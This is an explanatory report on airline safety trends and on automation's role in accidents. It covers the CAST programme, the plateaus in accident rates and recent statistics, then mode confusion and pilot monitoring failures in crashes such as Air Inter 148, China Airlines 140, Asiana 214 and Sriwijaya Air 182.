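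Airlines were also starting to look for safety problems in routine flights, not just in accidents. US Airways copied data from its flight recorders and found that many of its aircraft were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply. The FAA changed the approach procedure there, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in 2007.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement CAST produced. The worldwide rate of serious accidents to Western-built jets fell from 1.06 per million departures in 1995–1999 to 0.58 in 2000–2004, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures published by FlightGlobal. But in April 2000, measures were under way for only two of the six commercial aviation problems on the government and industry agenda, so CAST's projects came too late to explain all of that fall. FlightGlobal also credits terrain warnings, ICAO's audits of national regulators from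 1999, and crews' growing familiarity with digital cockpits.

### Did the US reach its target?

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that "fatality risk" fell 83% from 1998 to 2008. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, using three-year averages, reported a smaller fall of about 65% in fatal accidents per departure.

When the newspaper published its figure in October 2007, the year's only fatal accident was a mechanic's fall while closing the door of a parked Boeing 737. The fatal accident rate gives that accident the same weight as a crash that kills everyone on board. Fatality risk instead gives more weight to accidents that kill a larger share of the people on board. For example, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 fatal or hull-loss accidents as equivalent to the deaths of 13.9 full planeloads of people, or about a fifth of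 a planeload per accident on average.

Both percentages can be right if the remaining accidents were less deadly. In a made-up example, 100 fatal accidents kill an average of 40% of the people on board, which equals 40 planeloads. If traffic stays the same, a 65% cut in accidents would leave 35, and an 83% cut in deaths would leave 6.8 planeloads. The average accident would then kill 19% of the people on board, about half the earlier share. This fits a programme that began with flight into terrain and loss of control, which often kill everyone on board. The two figures also cover slightly different years.

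AeroSafety World gives a third figure, 73%, which is CAST's estimate of how much risk its projects had removed by late 2007. The estimate depends on analysts' effectiveness scores, not on recorded outcomes.

The 65% figure also doesn't match the rates the newspaper gave, which fell by about 56%, from one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures in 1997 to one in about 4.5 million ten years later. The larger figure may come from the official baseline, the average for 1994 to 1996. Those years were unusually bad, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat without any programme. One in 4.5 million (0.22 per million) is only about a quarter lower than the Gore Commission's 0.3 per million, although the two may not count the same flights.

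The fall continued after 2007, whatever its exact size by then. According to the FAA, US airline deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years to 2018.

### The second plateau

In 2010 Flight International reviewed the previous decade and concluded that "improvement stopped six years ago". It argued that airlines had used up the benefits of 1990s safety strategies and needed radically new ideas.

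The figures available at the time supported the view that safety gains had levelled off. The Flight Safety Foundation's rate for serious jet accidents was 0.55 per million departures in 2005–2009, only 5% below the rate for the previous five years. A fall of 7% a year would have lowered it by 30% over the same period. *Leveling off* (Burin, 2011) reported a rate of 0.54 for 2010.

IATA (2011) described 2010 as the safest year ever. Western-built jets had 0.61 hull losses per million flights that year, 42% fewer than in 2001, which implies a 2001 rate of about 1.05. These figures are also consistent with a plateau, because about nine-tenths of the fall had happened by 2006, when the rate was 0.65.

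The plateau did not affect all airlines equally. In its review of 2010, Flight International reported that the hull-loss rate for IATA's member airlines had dropped to a record low of 0.28 per million flights, while the world average remained at about 0.66. FlightGlobal explained that many countries had not yet adopted the data-driven methods behind the last period of rapid improvement. If the leading airlines were still improving, worldwide safety had not reached a technical limit.

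The rate then began to fall again. In Boeing's figures, the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in 2006–2015, a fall of almost 9% a year, and the hull-loss rate was 58% lower. IATA's figures show a slower fall, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, or about 5% a year.

The rate for all accidents in Boeing's figures, including those without deaths, fell by only 35%. Many of these accidents are minor. Of the 36 that Boeing lists for 2025, ten were tail strikes, in which the tail scrapes the runway, and none caused a reported injury. The overall accident rate can therefore look flat while fatal accidents become much rarer.

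### Is there a floor?

In *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* (2001), the French human factors specialist René Amalberti argued on theoretical grounds that safety progress almost stops once a system has only about one disaster per ten million events. Accidents in such a system come from unlucky combinations of small faults, none of which is dangerous alone. Reports of individual faults then do little to predict the next disaster, and additional rules and equipment complicate the system without making it much safer.

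The safest countries have since improved well beyond that level. Barnett estimated the risk in the lowest-risk group at one death per 33 million boardings for 2008–2017. For 2018–2022, he found a risk of about one per 80 million in both that group and the next safest. The later figure is uncertain because it is based on 153 passenger deaths, 123 of them in a single crash, but even a risk several times higher would be below one in ten million.

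CAST's experience is also evidence against the idea that small faults are uninformative, since CAST and the airlines mainly studied those faults. Amalberti's argument that old methods become less effective over time is better supported. A United Airlines executive who helped lead CAST said in 2007 that there were too few crashes left to learn from statistically. Further progress then depended on finding another source of information.

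### The figures for 2024 and 2025

The latest complete year of data is 2025. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) has the widest coverage in the table below, including smaller propeller aircraft. IATA's totals come from newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025*.

| Publisher | Fatal accidents, 2024 | Fatal accidents, 2025 | Deaths, 2024 | Deaths, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 10 | 4 | 296 | 387 |
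| IATA | 7 | 8 | 244 | 394 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | 15 | 12 | 268 on board, 3 on the ground | 420 on board, 33 on the ground |

All three sources show more deaths in 2025, but they differ on whether fatal accidents became more common. They also differ on the types of accident. IATA found no losses of control in flight that year, while the Flight Safety Foundation counted six, five of them fatal, including the crash of a small Jetstream 32 propeller airliner in Honduras.

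In ICAO's figures, deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 in 2024 to 78 in 2025. Barnett's rate for 2018–2022 was 73. If it had kept falling by 7% a year, it would have reached about 55 in 2024 and 51 in 2025, so both years were worse than the trend. This is weak evidence of a new plateau, because one crash, Air India 171, accounts for 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025. Without it, the 2025 rate would have been about 26. Barnett prefers to compare whole decades because annual totals vary so much. For example, 12 people died on flights in 2017 and 473 in 2018.

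The manufacturers leave out Air India 171, which makes little difference to the long-run accident rate. Including it in Boeing's latest ten years would raise the number of fatal accidents from 31 to 32 and change the 60% fall to 59%. It would have a much larger effect on deaths, raising the number killed on board from 1,115 to 1,356, or by 22%.

### How much more can automation add?

A safety device can still be preventing accidents after the accident rate has levelled off. Suppose that aircraft without some device have ten accidents per million flights and aircraft with it have six. As airlines fit the device, the overall rate falls from ten towards six. Once every aircraft has it, the rate stays at six, although the device is still preventing four accidents per million flights.

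The safety gains from basic autopilots probably levelled off long ago, because airliners have had them since the first jets. The gains from terrain warning have nearly levelled off, because almost every flight now has the equipment. Envelope protection can still spread, because generation 4 aircraft, which have it, make only 59% of flights.

Airlines can also get more out of equipment they all already have. US airlines and the FAA pooled their safety data and found that terrain warnings sometimes sounded when there was no danger, which led pilots to take them less seriously. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) developed two measures to reduce these warnings, and pilots then reported fewer false alarms.

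It is harder to test whether automation causes as many accidents as it prevents. Investigators can list the accidents in which automation played a part, but accidents that automation prevented usually leave no record. No published count appears to compare the two. Oster and his co-authors warned that more automation could at some point become counterproductive, because people would have more to take over when it failed, but they did not claim to know where that point was. Flight International blamed years of automated flying for pilots' lack of manual practice, but judged that modern flight decks improved safety.

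Airbus's figures for the last ten years allow a rough comparison of the fatal accidents automation prevented with those it caused. Generation 3 jets had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, while generation 4 jets, which have envelope protection, had none. If envelope protection explains that difference, it prevented about 0.06 fatal accidents per million flights. Generation 4's fatal accident rate from all causes was 0.04, so automation would have prevented more fatal accidents on these jets than it caused, even if it had caused all of them. However, the difference is small, and the comparison excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved an automatic function, because the MAX counts as generation 3.

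## How often is automation a factor in accidents, and in which kinds?

Automation contributed to at least five of the 31 fatal accidents that Boeing counts for 2016 to 2025, or about one in six. An accident is considered automation-related here if investigators found that the behaviour of automation, or the crew's use or understanding of it, contributed to the accident. Nobody keeps an official count of such accidents, so the true number may be higher. The most detailed study of the subject dates from 2013 and covers only accidents that the researchers picked for their relevance to automation.

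### Why there is no official count

Official statistics group accidents by what happened to the aircraft. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) assigns one main category to each of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's report, as follows.

| Category | Fatal accidents, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|
| Loss of control in flight | 6 |
| Runway excursion, undershoot or abnormal runway contact | 6 |
| Vehicle, aircraft or person in the way on a runway | 3 |
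| System failure, other than engines | 3 |
| Engine failure | 2 |
| Ground handling | 2 |
| Flight into terrain, mid-air collision, bird strike, icing, turbulence, fire, fuel, obstacle on takeoff or landing, other | 1 each |

Automation could play a part in most of these accident categories. Both 737 MAX crashes involved the same automatic function, yet the Lion Air crash of 2018 is classified as a loss of control and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 2019 as a system failure. A search of either category alone would miss one of the crashes.

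Investigation reports contain more detail, but PARC/CAST (2013), a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, found that what they examine varies between agencies around the world and between reports from the same agency. If a report omits whether the pilots understood the autopilot's mode, readers can't tell whether the investigators found no problem or never looked. Investigators often can't establish what the pilots intended or how they were using the automation, especially if the pilots died.

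The meaning of "automation error" has also changed. If a Boeing 707 pilot tuned the wrong radio beacon and the autopilot followed it, people called that a navigation error. A pilot who enters the wrong waypoint in a flight management system (FMS) today makes much the same mistake, but it is likely to count as an automation error.

### The 1996 study

In 1994 a China Airlines A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its pilots and autopilot worked against each other. The crash prompted an FAA report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). A team from the FAA, NASA and the European regulators, with advisers from three American universities, studied the automated airliners of Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The team read accident and incident reports, pilots' confidential reports to NASA and earlier research, and met manufacturers, airlines and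 pilots' unions.

The FAA team concentrated on finding weaknesses rather than measuring how often they caused accidents. It argued that accident rates can't be tied to a particular weakness in design or training. It also disagreed with people in the industry who repeatedly told it that a design feature must be safe because it had never caused an accident. Most accidents, the team answered, have precursors, such as errors that crews often make and usually catch. In November 1995, for example, an American Airlines MD-80 descended too low while approaching Bradley airport in Connecticut, clipped some treetops and landed short of the runway. The team classed this as an incident but called it very nearly a fatal accident.

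For every aircraft type it studied, the team heard concerns about pilots losing track of the automation's modes. It also concluded that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation.

According to Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), this study found incorrect settings in 28% of reports, improper use of systems in 15%, and lack of mode awareness in only 6%. The study's summary of findings does not include these percentages. The 6% figure is probably too low, because pilots can't easily report a mode change they never noticed.

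### The 2013 study

PARC/CAST set out to update the FAA's work. The group used four main kinds of evidence and also interviewed eleven airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

| Evidence | Amount | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports, worldwide | 26 | Few cases, and the pilots often could not be interviewed |
| Reports on major incidents, worldwide | 20 | Few cases |
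| Voluntary reports to NASA, US only | 734 | People choose what to report |
| Normal flights watched by trained observers, worldwide | 9,155 | Hardly any end in an accident |

The accidents and major incidents either happened after the 1996 study or had final reports published after it. The group used only reports available by July 2009, so it did not cover two well-known accidents from earlier that year, Turkish Airlines 1951 and Air France 447.

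The group coded the accidents, major incidents and voluntary reports in the same way:

1. A few members read each report and dropped it if it did not concern the systems that control the flight path, such as the autopilot, autothrottle and FMS.
2. They filled in a form on the systems involved, any problems with design or training, the threats the crew faced (such as bad weather), the errors made, and any unsafe state the aircraft reached.
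3. They had to agree on the coding. They relied on what the original report said and did not reinvestigate.
4. The group then calculated how often each item appeared and which items tended to appear together.

The table below gives the main results for accidents. One accident can count in several rows, and the numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

| Factor | Share of the 26 accidents | Number |
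|---|---|---|
| Manual handling error | Over 60% | At least 16 |
| Pilots out of the control loop (not ready to take over) | Over 50% | At least 14 |
| Mode selection error | 27% | 7 |
| Pilots too confident in the automation | About 25% | 6 or 7 |
| Aircraft malfunction | 15% | 4 |

Manual handling errors here include poor flying by hand, setting the flaps wrongly, mismanaging the autothrottle, and failing to take control after the autopilot disconnects. These errors often appeared in the same accidents as poor understanding of the automation and difficulty in flying manually after the automation had been in control. Many of them therefore involve how control is shared or passed between the pilot and the automation.

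The share of accidents involving mode selection errors is uncertain. PARC/CAST put it at 27%, but an appendix to the same report gives the number of such accidents as only two, which would be 8%. The appendix lists two kinds of mode error, so that number may be a count of error types instead of accidents. The group also suspected that investigators often lack the data to identify these errors.

Errors in programming the FMS were especially common in the voluntary reports, 60% of which described a mistake in using the flight management computer. In the accidents, some crews entered data wrongly and did not check how it changed the aircraft's path. Others were so busy programming that they missed callouts and continued an unstable approach.

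The reports reflect local events and what pilots choose to write about, so the 60% figure does not mean that 60% of pilots' mistakes are of this kind. For example, almost 60% of the reports described an aircraft straying sideways from its route. These cases peaked around the end of 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth had just introduced new departure routes that depended on the FMS. Both airports withdrew the routes because of the problems.

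### What the percentages leave out

None of these percentages is a share of all accidents. The group selected its 26 accidents because they involved flight-path systems, and warned readers not to treat the results as frequencies. Suppose there were 200 accidents in the same period, and 16 of the 26 selected ones involved manual handling errors. The overall share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 174 accidents involved such errors, to 95%, if all of them did.

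The accidents selected as relevant were also not necessarily caused by automation. The group's list includes a 2006 mid-air collision over the Amazon, which investigators blamed mainly on air traffic control.

A factor's share of accidents means little unless it is compared with how often the factor occurs on normal flights. Malfunctions contributed to 15% of the accidents, but the observers also recorded them on about 20% of normal flights. The comparison is rough, because the observers noted malfunctions whether or not they had consequences, whereas investigators listed only those that contributed to the accident. Still, it shows that a problem can appear in many accident reports without being unusual.

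### A minimum count for 2016 to 2025

No study from 2020 to 2026 appears to have repeated this work. But investigators' findings on the best-known recent accidents are enough for a minimum count. Besides the two 737 MAX crashes, at least three of Boeing's 31 fatal accidents involved automation:

- **Emirates 521 (Dubai, 2016).** The crew tried to abandon a landing after the wheels had touched the runway. They expected the autothrottle to add power, but the switch that commands this does not work after touchdown.
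- **Atlas Air 3591 (Texas, 2019).** A pilot accidentally activated the mode for abandoning a landing, became disoriented and pushed the aircraft into a dive.
- **Sriwijaya Air 182 (Indonesia, 2021).** The autothrottle reduced power on one engine but not on the other, and the crew did not notice in time.

These five accidents make up 16% of the 31, and their 411 deaths on board are 37% of the 1,115 total. The two MAX crashes account for 346 of those deaths. Four of the five are among the six accidents Boeing classifies as loss of control, so automation has been a factor in most recent accidents of that type. Neither this count nor Boeing's total includes Air India 171.

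### Three mechanisms

Automation-related accidents mostly happen in one of three ways.

- **The crew loses track.** The automation is on, but the pilots misunderstand or fail to notice what it is doing.
- **Sudden handover.** The automation switches off, and the pilots have to take over an aircraft they were not flying by hand.
- **False data.** A sensor gives a wrong measurement, and the automation acts on it.

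An accident can involve more than one mechanism. Ice gave Air France 447 false speed readings, but the autopilot disconnected instead of following them, so the table below lists that accident as a sudden handover. On Turkish Airlines 1951, the autothrottle stayed on and cut the power because of a false height reading. The table lists that accident under false data, although the crew was also slow to notice.

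| Accident | Date | Phase | Mechanism | Outcome | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern 401, Miami | Dec 1972 | Approach (broken off) | Crew loses track | Flew into ground | 101 |
| Air Inter 148, Strasbourg | Jan 1992 | Approach | Crew loses track | Flew into ground | 87 |
| China Airlines 140, Nagoya | Apr 1994 | Approach | Crew loses track | Lost control | 264 |
| American 965, Cali | Dec 1995 | Descent | Crew loses track | Flew into ground | 159 |
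| Birgenair 301, Puerto Plata | Feb 1996 | Climb | False data | Lost control | 189 |
| Turkish 1951, Amsterdam | Feb 2009 | Approach | False data | Lost control | 9 |
| Air France 447, Atlantic | Jun 2009 | Cruise | Sudden handover | Lost control | 228 |
| Asiana 214, San Francisco | Jul 2013 | Approach | Crew loses track | Landed short | 3 |
| AirAsia 8501, Java Sea | Dec 2014 | Cruise | Sudden handover | Lost control | 162 |
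| Lion Air 610, Java Sea | Oct 2018 | Climb | False data | Lost control | 189 |
| Ethiopian 302, near Addis Ababa | Mar 2019 | Climb | False data | Lost control | 157 |
| Sriwijaya 182, Java Sea | Jan 2021 | Climb | Crew loses track | Lost control | 62 |

These are well-known examples, not a random sample, so the number of rows for each mechanism does not measure how common it is. The phases of flight do fit the mechanisms, though. Crews often lose track of modes and settings during descent, when they change them most. A faulty sensor may become apparent soon after takeoff, as the aircraft gains speed and height. Sudden handovers are especially dangerous in cruise, where the autopilot has usually been flying for a long time and the thin air leaves less margin between normal flight and a stall.

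Gawron describes 26 automation-related accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013. Eighteen happened between the start of descent and the end of the landing, five during takeoff or climb, and one in cruise. This pattern is not unique to automation, since final approach and landing account for nearly half of all fatal accidents.

Observations of normal flights suggest that crews routinely have difficulty managing automation modes during climb and descent. PARC/CAST analysed observers' notes on flights where the crew had used automation notably well or badly. Poor use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the low ratings for takeoff and climb, and more than 40% of those for descent, approach and landing.

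### Has the number risen?

The number of automation-related accidents must have risen at first, since pilots could not confuse automation modes before aircraft had them. It is harder to establish whether the number has risen since the 1990s. PARC/CAST worried that weaknesses in manual flying might be getting worse, because accidents involving them continued to occur. Those accidents are a reason for concern, but they could continue even if their rate were steady or falling.

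Automation's share of accidents can also grow without any increase in the number of automation-related accidents. In Boeing's figures, the number of fatal accidents fell by about half between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, so the earlier decade had roughly 62. If automation had contributed to five in each decade, its share would have doubled from 8% to 16%, but the rate of automation-related accidents per flight would have fallen by 18% because there were 22% more departures. Terrain warnings could raise automation's share in this way, since they prevent many accidents unrelated to automation.

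Lists of examples can't answer the question either. Twenty of Gawron's 26 cases date from 1988 to 1996, and only two are later. The list draws heavily on the FAA's 1996 study and omits Air France 447 and both MAX crashes, so the small number of later cases is not evidence that the problem almost disappeared.

The best available comparison is between two minimum counts. Gawron's list has eight fatal airliner accidents from 1990 to 1996, or about 1.1 a year, excluding a test flight and a propeller aircraft. The five identified for 2016 to 2025 come to 0.5 a year, even though airlines were making far more flights by then. Different people compiled the counts using different criteria, but the results suggest that fatal automation-related accidents have become rarer, even if they now make up a larger share of the total.

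## Why do pilots lose track of what the automation is doing?

Pilots lose track of automation mainly through mode confusion and monitoring failure. In mode confusion, they misunderstand which mode is active or what it does, often because the same knob or lever has different effects in different modes, or because the mode changed without anyone selecting it. In monitoring failure, the displays show the problem but the pilots don't check them, partly because the system has almost always worked before. Serious accidents tend to involve both, since a wrong mode does little harm if someone notices it within a few seconds.

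### One knob for two settings

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud. The crew had planned to descend along a radio beam, but switched approaches late to avoid a delay. The new approach had no beam for the descent, so the captain had to set the descent angle on the autopilot panel. He had told his co-pilot it would be 3.3 degrees.

The autopilot could follow either a descent angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet per minute. Pilots switched between the two with a button in the middle of the panel and set the value for either with a knob further to the right. The display window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as 3.3 and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as 33.

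The two settings are related by

descent rate = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent angle gives a descent rate of about 820 feet per minute. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute, four times as fast, on a path of about 11 degrees. Just under a minute after leaving 5,000 feet, it hit a mountain at 2,620 feet. It should have been at about 4,300 feet at that point, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

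French investigators never established why the aircraft descended so fast. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) rates two explanations as "quite probable". One is that the captain thought the autopilot was in angle mode, because he had forgotten to press the button for it or had pressed an identical one that switched the altitude display to metres. The other is that he knew it was in vertical speed mode but dialled the number from his briefing without thinking about the units. The Commission considered an equipment fault "not very probable" but could not exclude one, because another A320's panel was later found to pass on wrong values.

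Only the first explanation is mode confusion in the strict sense, but the shared knob and window made both errors easier to make. The digits in the window were three times as large as the label showing the mode. The main flight display repeated the selected heading, speed and altitude but not the selected rate or angle of descent, so the pilots could not check that number anywhere else. The Commission of Investigation estimated from incident reports that crews made this kind of error, and did not notice it for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. At that rate, a fleet flying a million hours a year would have about ten cases, nearly all harmless.

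The investigators could not show that the layout had caused this error, but they concluded that the design of the controls could have contributed (quoted by Aviation Safety Network). Within about a month of the crash, the French authorities were warning airlines about confusing the two modes, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993).

The pilots also had most of a minute to catch the mistake. For about 40 seconds the vertical speed needle sat at the end of its scale, with the figure beside it in amber. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed the aircraft speeding up and extended the airbrakes, but apparently did not ask why it was accelerating. Twelve seconds later he said "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend", and the co-pilot carried on talking about lining up with the runway. The aircraft had turned too tightly on to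 its approach, and both pilots were busy correcting its sideways position.

The flight director's bars were centred, which made it look as if all was well. The bars centre whenever the aircraft is following the commands of the selected mode, even if that mode is the wrong one. Neither pilot had much experience of the A320, with 162 hours for the captain and 61 for the co-pilot. The Commission also simulated the terrain warning that this aircraft lacked, and found that it would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact, early enough for the crew to climb clear.

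### Pushing against the autopilot

An airliner's horizontal tail has two moving parts. The elevator, hinged at the back, responds at once when the pilot pushes or pulls the control column. The stabilizer, the large surface in front of it, moves slowly and sets the aircraft's balance, or trim. As China Airlines 140, an Airbus A300, approached Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, the first officer was pushing the elevator one way while the autopilot moved the stabilizer the other.

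The sequence below comes from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | At about 1,070 feet, the first officer, flying by hand, accidentally triggers the go lever, which selects the mode for abandoning a landing. Engine power rises. |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which also go into go-around mode. The first officer keeps pushing the column to get back down to the approach path. |
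| About 30 | The autopilot has moved the stabilizer from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, its limit. |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots. The stabilizer stays where it is. |
| 52 | An automatic stall protection raises engine power, which pushes the nose up further. |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward, but the nose keeps rising. |
| 66 | The captain gives up on landing and adds power. The nose later reaches 53 degrees and the aircraft stalls. |
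| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. |

In go-around mode, the autopilot was set to climb. The first officer pushed to keep the nose down, so the autopilot moved the stabilizer to raise it, and he pushed harder. At first the two inputs cancelled out and the aircraft flew level, so its motion didn't reveal the conflict. But the stabilizer has about three times the area of the elevator, which the first officer was controlling, and its effect eventually became stronger. He seems to have tried his trim switch three times, without result, because the switch does not work while the autopilot is on.

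The captain could see on the display that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and he told the first officer about it several times, but the pilots seem not to have known how to leave that mode. They apparently pressed the button for landing mode, but on this aircraft that button has no effect in go-around mode until the pilot has selected other modes for both climb and direction.

The pilots also did not seem to understand what pushing the column would do. In most modes on this A300, a push of about 15 kilograms-force disconnected the autopilot, but in go-around mode the autopilot stayed on and kept trimming against the pilot. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission suggested that the captain's experience on the Boeing 747 may have led him to expect that he could override the autopilot.

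In three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, the pilot and autopilot had also worked against each other and left the stabilizer far out of balance. In June 1993 Airbus offered a change that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing the control column. Airbus classed the change as "Recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair, but none did before the crash. A warning sound might also have alerted the crew that the stabilizer was moving, but Airbus had disabled it during autopilot flight after British regulators asked for it to sound less during automatic landings.

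### An autothrottle that stopped holding speed

Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 because it was too low and too slow. Three passengers died. The crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed. According to the US accident report, the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the pilot flying had a "faulty mental model" of the automation.

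The weather was clear, but the radio beam for the descent was out of service. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilot flying had never flown such an approach by eye in a 777 outside a simulator, and felt stressed about it. He was too high and selected a mode called flight level change, which flies the aircraft toward the altitude set on the panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then changed to a mode called hold, in which it leaves the levers where they are.

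Flight level change controls speed with pitch, not thrust, so disconnecting the autopilot removed automatic speed control. The autothrottle, in hold, did not take over, and only the pilots could stop the aircraft from slowing down. Brennan and Li (2017) explain in *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation* that the 777's autothrottle, even when switched off, can normally prevent the aircraft from flying too slowly, but this mode disabled that last safeguard.

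The crew came close to restoring speed control by accident. The pilot flying asked for the flight director to be turned off. Each pilot has a separate one, and if both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding speed, according to NTSB slides. But the crew turned one back on before the other was off. The aircraft went below the proper path at about 500 feet, sinking at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines still at idle. About 20 seconds later, at 90 feet, the pilot monitoring called out "speed" and added power. The aircraft was flying at 110 knots, against a target of 137.

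The NTSB found that the crew had mismanaged the descent and failed to watch the speed. It also found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot had made a mode error more likely, and that neither Boeing's manuals nor Asiana's training had described this complexity adequately. According to KQED, American and European regulators had warned Boeing about this behaviour before the accident.

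### Do pilots know which mode they are in?

Three accidents can't show how common this kind of confusion is among ordinary pilots, so researchers have looked for it in simulators. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), the psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated Boeing 737. Some tasks were routine, and others tested whether the pilots knew what the automation was doing and could predict what it would do next. The pilots generally handled the routine tasks well. Most of their difficulties came in unusual situations with little time, because they lost track of modes or didn't know how the modes worked.

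Sarter and Woods later ran a similar experiment, published as *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (2000), with 18 experienced A320 pilots in a full flight simulator. Mode errors still occurred. There were also more chances for pilots to intervene too late or not at all when the automation did something unwanted, possibly because the A320's systems did more without a new command from the crew. If one pilot presses a wrong button, the other might see it, but when a mode changes automatically, the only cue is a new abbreviation on the display.

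To measure how often pilots look at those abbreviations, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots for *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). The pilots flew a simulated flight of about an hour that included several automation problems. They looked at basic flight information, such as speed and height, far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check a mode after selecting it, or to notice when one changed automatically. Sometimes they looked at the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the flight.

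The last result matters for accidents like Nagoya, where the captain read the mode correctly but still could not act on it, so checking the display more often would not have helped him much. If the captain at Strasbourg believed he was in angle mode, a glance at the mode display might have been enough to reveal the mistake. All three experiments used scenarios designed to be difficult, so they show how pilots lose track but not how often this happens on a normal flight.

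### Watching a system that rarely fails

Pilots may stop watching the automation even when they understand it perfectly. The classic experiment on this is reported in Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). The participants, who were not pilots, did three tasks at once on a computer. They kept a moving target centred and managed fuel levels by hand, while an automatic system monitored engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Their third task was to catch any malfunction the system missed.

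The gauges showed 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. For one group, the automatic system always caught the same share of them. For another, it alternated every ten minutes between catching 14 and catching 9. Participants with the constant system detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose system kept changing. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

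In a further experiment, participants whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, whether reliability was constant or not. So constant reliability made people miss failures only when other tasks competed for their attention, as they usually do in a cockpit. The NASA design paper *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, cites studies in which automation reduced pilots' physical workload but increased their mental workload.

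One possible explanation was that the gauges were easy to neglect because they were at the edge of the screen. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1997 with 12 participants by moving the gauges to the centre, and the effect remained.

These results don't apply directly to airline pilots, who are trained, work with a colleague and have their own lives at stake. But even the better of the two automatic systems missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, whereas a pilot may go for years without seeing an autothrottle fail. Such rare failures should make it harder to keep checking.

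### An unnoticed difference in thrust

The clearest recent accident of this kind is the crash of Sriwijaya Air 182, a Boeing 737-500, within five minutes of takeoff from Jakarta on 9 January 2021. All 62 people on board died. As the aircraft climbed, the autothrottle moved the left thrust lever back until that engine was at 34%, while the right engine stayed at about 92%, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the left.

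The autopilot corrected for the pull, which kept the aircraft steady and hid the problem until the correction was no longer enough. AIN's *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022) reports that the autopilot disengaged at about 10,700 feet and the aircraft rolled more than 45 degrees to the left. The autothrottle was faulty, and the lever positions, engine instruments and bank angle all showed that something was wrong, so the accident need not have involved mode confusion.

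This autothrottle had not always worked. Maintenance logs listed 65 unresolved problems with it since 2013, so the accident is an imperfect match for the laboratory experiments, although the logs don't show how often these two pilots had seen it fail.

### Is "complacency" an explanation?

KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigator, named "automation complacency" as a possible reason why the Sriwijaya crew did not notice the thrust difference. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that "complacency" only renames the error it is meant to explain, and that nobody could prove such an explanation wrong. If the only evidence that a crew was complacent is that it missed something, complacency cannot explain why the crew missed it.

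A related objection is that missing a failure does not show that someone was watching too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that one must first work out how often a sensible operator would check. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours and a pilot checks it every ten seconds, the pilot will make 3.6 million checks for each failure, and each one takes attention away from something else. Checking less often may be better, even though it will sometimes miss a failure. The Air Inter investigators similarly wrote that pilots need some confidence in a system, because otherwise they would have to check it constantly.

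Researchers can test complacency as an explanation for an error by measuring attention separately from the error itself. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treat complacency as a way people divide their attention between tasks, which researchers can observe with eye-tracking. For example, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air traffic controllers an automatic aid that failed to warn them of two aircraft on conflicting paths. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. If both groups had looked at it equally often, the result would have counted against this explanation.

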